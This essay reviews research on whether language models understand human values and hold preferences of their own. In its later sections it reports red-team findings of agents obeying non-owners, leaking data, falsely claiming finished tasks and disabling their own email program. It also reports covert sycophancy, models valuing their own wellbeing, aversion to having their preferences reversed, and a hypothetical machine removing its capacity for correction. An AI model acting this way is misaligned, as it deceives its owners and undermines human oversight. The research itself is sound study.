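Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argues that language models have made part of alignment easier than researchers at MIRI predicted. He separates three achievements: a machine that understands human values, a function that people can consult about the value of any outcome, and a machine that cares about maximising that function. The first doesn't provide the second, because a machine that understands human values might lie or stay silent.

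Barnett claimed that GPT-4, then a leading language model, was on the way to providing the function. It gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally did what its users meant, even when their literal words allowed something else. He expected that a similar model that could also handle images would soon be able to tell people whether an outcome was good, about as reliably as an ordinary person could. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values.

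Programmers might never think to label a smiling figurine as worthless, but a language model will now readily answer that a planet of figurines is no substitute for happy people, because it has learned from an enormous amount of text in which people discuss what matters to them and why. This wouldn't stop another machine from making figurines, but it gives designers an easy way to notice that a goal has left something out.

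Soares, whom Barnett quotes, thinks that most of the alignment problem is getting a powerful mind to pursue any chosen goal at all, and that choosing the goal is a much smaller part. He also recalled that people had always expected a capable AI to work out the concept of value by reading Wikipedia and watching some humans, and had thought the hard part was making it care. On this account, GPT-4's good answers are what people should have expected from a capable machine, and are no reason to think alignment is easier.

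### What researchers had written before

The older texts mostly support Barnett's history. In 2008 Yudkowsky described the real problem as one of communication, because training data could never fully define the boundaries of a category such as "good". In another early essay, he imagined someone who wishes for their mother to be far from the centre of a burning building, and a device that grants the wish whether or not she survives. He concluded that a safe wish would have to contain all the judgements the person would make.

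MIRI's writers still described this as a major difficulty years later. Soares wrote in 2016 that extracting preferences safely from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, he used as an example the cartoon in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. The first difficulty he named was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. An entry on Arbital, a reference site on alignment, suggested that a function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns the universe's true value would probably solve the whole problem of identifying values.

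But the same writers never thought understanding was enough. Soares made the point about contraception in 2015, and Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, wrote an essay titled *The genie knows but doesn't care*. Barnett reads Bensinger's genie as caring a great deal about the utility function its programmers wrote, and as indifferent only to what they meant by it. That reading is fair, and it means the essay warns about badly specified goals as well as about motivation.

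MIRI's researchers expected it to be hard both to specify values and to get a machine to adopt them, but specifying them has turned out to be easier than they suggested. Bensinger has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not expect machines to handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early. In 2010 Yudkowsky praised a remark that controlling the Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence. If that had been true, a machine would have understood people's values only when it was nearly too powerful to correct. Instead, developers have the advantage of machines that can discuss those values in detail and that they can still retrain.

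### Consulting a language model about value

The size of the gain depends on how people use the answers. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tests a method close to the one Barnett had in mind. An agent acting on a person's wishes asks a language model for numbers, such as how much the person would pay for an item, and builds a utility function from them. Suppose the model answers that a traveller would pay $60 more for flight A than for flight B, and $40 more for B than for C. If it also answers that she would pay $70 more for A than for C, no set of prices fits all three answers, because the first two imply a difference of $100. The paper tests six models on examples with flights, apartments and hotels, and finds large and persistent inconsistencies of this general kind. It concludes that no single utility function faithfully summarises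 the models' judgements.

The form of a question also affects the values a model expresses. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five leading models survey questions about values. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for an option's number instead of its text, often shifted the answers by more than the typical difference between people in different countries.

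Ordinary people are inconsistent too, so neither result refutes Barnett's comparison. But a person usually judges a few options, whereas a planning machine can search through millions and pick the one with the best rating. Suppose every plan is really worth 50 and the model's ratings contain random errors with a standard deviation of 5. The best-rated of ten plans will score about 58 on average. The best-rated of a million will score about 74, and all the apparent improvement will be error. Averaging many answers about each plan would shrink the random errors, but not the mistakes the model makes every time. A value function good enough to check a plan someone has proposed may therefore be unsafe for a powerful machine to maximise.

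### Do language models have preferences of their own?

A model can describe human values accurately and still tend to choose according to different values. To find out which values models act on, researchers give them repeated choices and look for a pattern. A "preference" in this work is a stable tendency to choose one thing over another, which leaves open whether the model feels anything.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of them, presenting each pair in both orders. They then assumed that each outcome has an average utility μ for the model and a variance σ², because the model's answers vary. The probability that it chooses x over y is

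P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time. A good fit between this formula and the choices means that something like a utility function can summarise them.

The fit improved as models became larger. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. Random choices would produce cycles in 25% of triples. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible outcomes. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest measured utility more than 60% of the time.

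Mazeika and colleagues measured some preferences that no developer would have chosen. For each country, they fitted a curve relating the number of lives to the model's utility, then compared the curves. By this measure, GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

Khan and colleagues repeated a simpler version of the country comparison with GPT-4o. On a four-point scale that forced it to favour one side, the model again ranked some countries' people above others. When the researchers added a neutral midpoint, it chose "no preference" for every pair of the 11 countries. They did not recalculate the exchange rates between lives, but their result makes those rates hard to interpret, because someone with no preference between two options may still always choose the more familiar one when forced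 to pick.

The neutral answers don't settle the matter either. Mazeika and colleagues had observed that GPT-4o may deny such preferences if asked outright, and developers have an obvious reason to train a model to answer that all lives matter equally. An egalitarian answer could therefore reflect equal concern for people or just a trained response. To find out which, one would have to observe what the model does when it has something to allocate.

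Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices is too easy a test. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved A to B. They made 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of an outcome that improve step by step, and compared every version with 30 other outcomes, 20 times each. They then plotted curves of how often the model chose the ladder's outcome, which should never fall as the outcome improves if the model is coherent. For GPT-5.4, 41.3% of the curves passed without time to reason and 58.6% with reasoning. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better in both conditions, at 54.1% and 74.3%.

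This is a strict test, since a single dip anywhere along the ladder makes the whole curve fail. If dips were independent, a pass rate of 58.6% would mean a dip at about 9% of the steps, and 41.3% would mean about 14%. Those dip rates fit a real but imperfect ordering better than no ordering, but they are still high for a machine that people might trust with decisions in untested circumstances.

A different explanation is that one model contains several rankings. If a model follows the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B equally often, it will choose A over B, B over C and C over A two times out of three, although each ranking alone is consistent. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested seven models whose weights are publicly available. One task was to decide which of two people a runaway car should hit. GPT-OSS 20B tended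 to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly tended to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. A mixture of rankings often predicted the models' choices better than a single ranking, even after Chawla and colleagues allowed for the wording and order of the questions.

Their main statistical test is less damaging to *Utility Engineering* than it appears. The test assumes that a model that prefers A to B and B to C must choose A over C at least as reliably as it makes either of the other choices. This follows when all outcomes are equally noisy, but Mazeika and colleagues let the noise differ from outcome to outcome. Suppose A is worth almost exactly 2, B is worth almost exactly 1, and C averages 0 with a standard deviation of 3. The model will nearly always choose A over B but will choose A over C only 75% of the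 time, even though it has a single ranking. True cycles, such as the one with the athlete, are better evidence against a single ranking.

Probably not every ranking in the mixture expresses a set of values, either. Chawla and colleagues found the equivalent of almost five rankings when OLMo 3 7B compared the populations of American cities, but only 2.4 when it decided whom to sacrifice. A question about population has one right answer, so the extra rankings probably come from different ways of guessing. Some of the rankings in the moral task could have a similar origin.

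### From choosing to acting

A model's stable ranking of outcomes could describe how it answers questions but have little influence on anything else it does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, measured the rankings of seven models and used them to correctly predict 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations. The instructions described a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won. The model had ranked that outcome high in one version of the instructions and low in the other.

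Other models judged the work without knowing which version had produced it. They preferred the work done for the favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When Zhou and Ackerman added an appeal to work hard, the judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time, so the models did have room to improve.

A model may have treated the promised funding as part of a story, as many people would. It may also not have been disposed to work harder for a reward, even one it would choose if offered directly. But the models wrote worse when success would fund something plainly harmful, and the judges preferred that work to work done with no sponsor only 40.5% of the time. Developers had probably trained the models to avoid helping with such causes. The results may therefore show that trained aversions affect a model's work more readily than preferences that nobody intended,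 though the experiment did not compare the two directly.

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) offered 20 models pairs of tasks and had each model perform the task it chose, so that its choices had consequences. The models tended to pick the shorter version of a task more often when the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative. They also strongly preferred questions that led to the kind of text they wrote when free to write anything. Unlike Ajayi and colleagues, Wang and colleagues found fewer cycles in more capable models.

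The experiment also gives a rough test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, which developers commonly say they want in their assistants. Wang and colleagues measured how a question's features affected the models' choices in Elo points, the scale used for chess ratings. The models favoured questions where a good answer could help a great deal (204 points, equivalent to picking the more helpful question about 76% of the time, other things being equal). They avoided questions with a high risk of harm (−120 points, or picking the less risky question about 67% of the time). But they avoided questions to which the honest answer would be unwelcome more strongly still (−310 points, or picking the other question about 86% of the time).

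Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy. It shows in which questions the model chooses to answer, so a user who sees only polite and accurate answers would not notice it. It isn't dishonesty, and a person might also prefer to avoid bearing bad news. The models labelled the questions and agreed only moderately with one another, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, an agent that chooses its own tasks could neglect the ones where honesty matters most without ever lying. Wang and colleagues note that Anthropic publishes similar measurements for its own models, but only along five dimensions, such as helpfulness and difficulty.

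Written instructions state more specifically what a system should do. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up agents based on Claude Opus and Kimi K2.5, with email accounts, storage and the ability to run commands on a computer. Files described each agent's personality and operating rules, and the software included them in the model's input at every turn. Each agent had an owner with authority over it. For two weeks, 20 researchers tried to make the agents misbehave.

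Some agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information, or reported that they had finished tasks when they had not. One was supposed to keep an email confidential but had no tool for deleting it, so it disabled its own email program and did not properly check that the information was gone. In other cases the agents resisted, for example by refusing to help forge an email. The researchers were looking for failures, so the eleven cases they describe show what can happen but not how often.

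When the agent disabled the email program, it acted as though confidentiality mattered, but it misjudged what would protect the secret and how much the attempt was worth to its owner. The fault could lie in its values, its understanding of the situation or its competence, and its behaviour alone doesn't show which. The agents could also edit the files containing their operating rules, so a written statement of values constrains such an agent only as far as the agent is already disposed to respect it.

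### Reading values from a machine's internal state

If behaviour is ambiguous, researchers might look inside the machine. Petersen's second philosophical problem of value learning is how to work out what a system values from its physical or computational structure. On his functionalist view, a system values something if it processes what it senses in a way that reliably steers its actions towards that thing.

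Petersen adapts an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Nobody thinks that an ordinary paperclip-making machine wants to make paperclips, because it stops as soon as someone feeds in the wire badly. Engineers could add sensors that detect when wire is running out, the ability to fetch more, protection against losing power, and ways to try new designs. Petersen argues that at some point a functionalist should accept that the machine really wants to make paperclips.

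Even when a machine understands human values, its own goal may be unclear. Suppose it is rewarded when its camera shows piles of paperclips. Its goal could be to do what its designers intended, to make paperclips, or to produce a certain pattern of camera data. All three explain its behaviour until it can tape a photograph of paperclips over the lens. Dennett doubts that there is always a fact about which description is right, but he thinks fewer descriptions fit a machine that can sense and act in more varied ways. A language model rewarded for honest answers poses the same difficulty, because its goal might be honesty, its raters' approval, or whatever signals a high reward.

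Interpretability research, which studies the insides of trained networks, has made some progress in measuring how much a model values something. When a model reads a description of an outcome, each layer produces a long list of numbers. Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes, which multiply each number by a fixed weight and add up the results, to predict the outcome's utility. In larger models, the probes predicted the model's choices almost as well as utilities fitted directly to those choices. The model's ranking of outcomes is therefore already present, in a simple form, when it represents a single outcome on its own.

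But the probe learns from the model's choices, so it will tend to miss values that those choices don't reveal. It may also pick up information that the model carries but never uses. And a high number for "a patient learns the truth about his illness" doesn't show whether the model values truth, the patient's autonomy or the kind of answer that people expect of an assistant. To find out, researchers would need to test outcomes that satisfy some of these but not others, and to alter the internal numbers and see which choices change. Such interventions are still crude, since changing one feature inside a network often affects several concepts at once.

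Mazeika and colleagues also tried to change a model's utilities. They built a synthetic citizens' assembly from census profiles, collected its preferences, and trained a model to match them. This reduced the model's political bias, including in situations outside the training. The result is encouraging evidence that developers can shift a model's choices towards a target. It doesn't settle Petersen's question, because a model trained this way could come to share the assembly's concerns or merely learn to predict its votes.

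### What more capable machines would change

Value learning has progressed most in producing a rough description of human values that people can use. Designers can now ask whether a plan neglects something that matters without first listing everything that does. There has been much less progress in making that description precise enough for a powerful search, and the experiments on preferences and behaviour give little assurance that a trained system has adopted the values it can describe.

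We also cannot assume that these results extend to stronger machines. The most capable model Wang and colleagues tested was GPT-5.4, and developers have since built better ones. Among the models tested, the more capable ones were more averse to tedious tasks, even though developers often reward models in training for doing such tasks. Greater capability therefore need not bring a model's preferences closer to what its developers want.

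A more capable machine could also resist having its values corrected. In Soares's example, a machine that values smiling figurines has a reason to remove the part of itself that learns, because it predicts that further training would make it value the figurines less. Understanding its makers better would help it predict such corrections.

Mazeika and colleagues looked for an early sign of this by including, among the outcomes models compared, some in which a model's preferences would later be reversed. Larger models were more averse to reversals of their stronger preferences. The study did not find that current models actively resist retraining, and Zhou and Ackerman's results give reason to doubt that ranking outcomes this way would lead to resistance. But those models were choosing between sentences or writing essays, and could not prevent anyone from changing them. Barnett's argument is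 most useful while models lack that ability, because people can then use a machine's knowledge of their values to find its mistakes and can still correct them.
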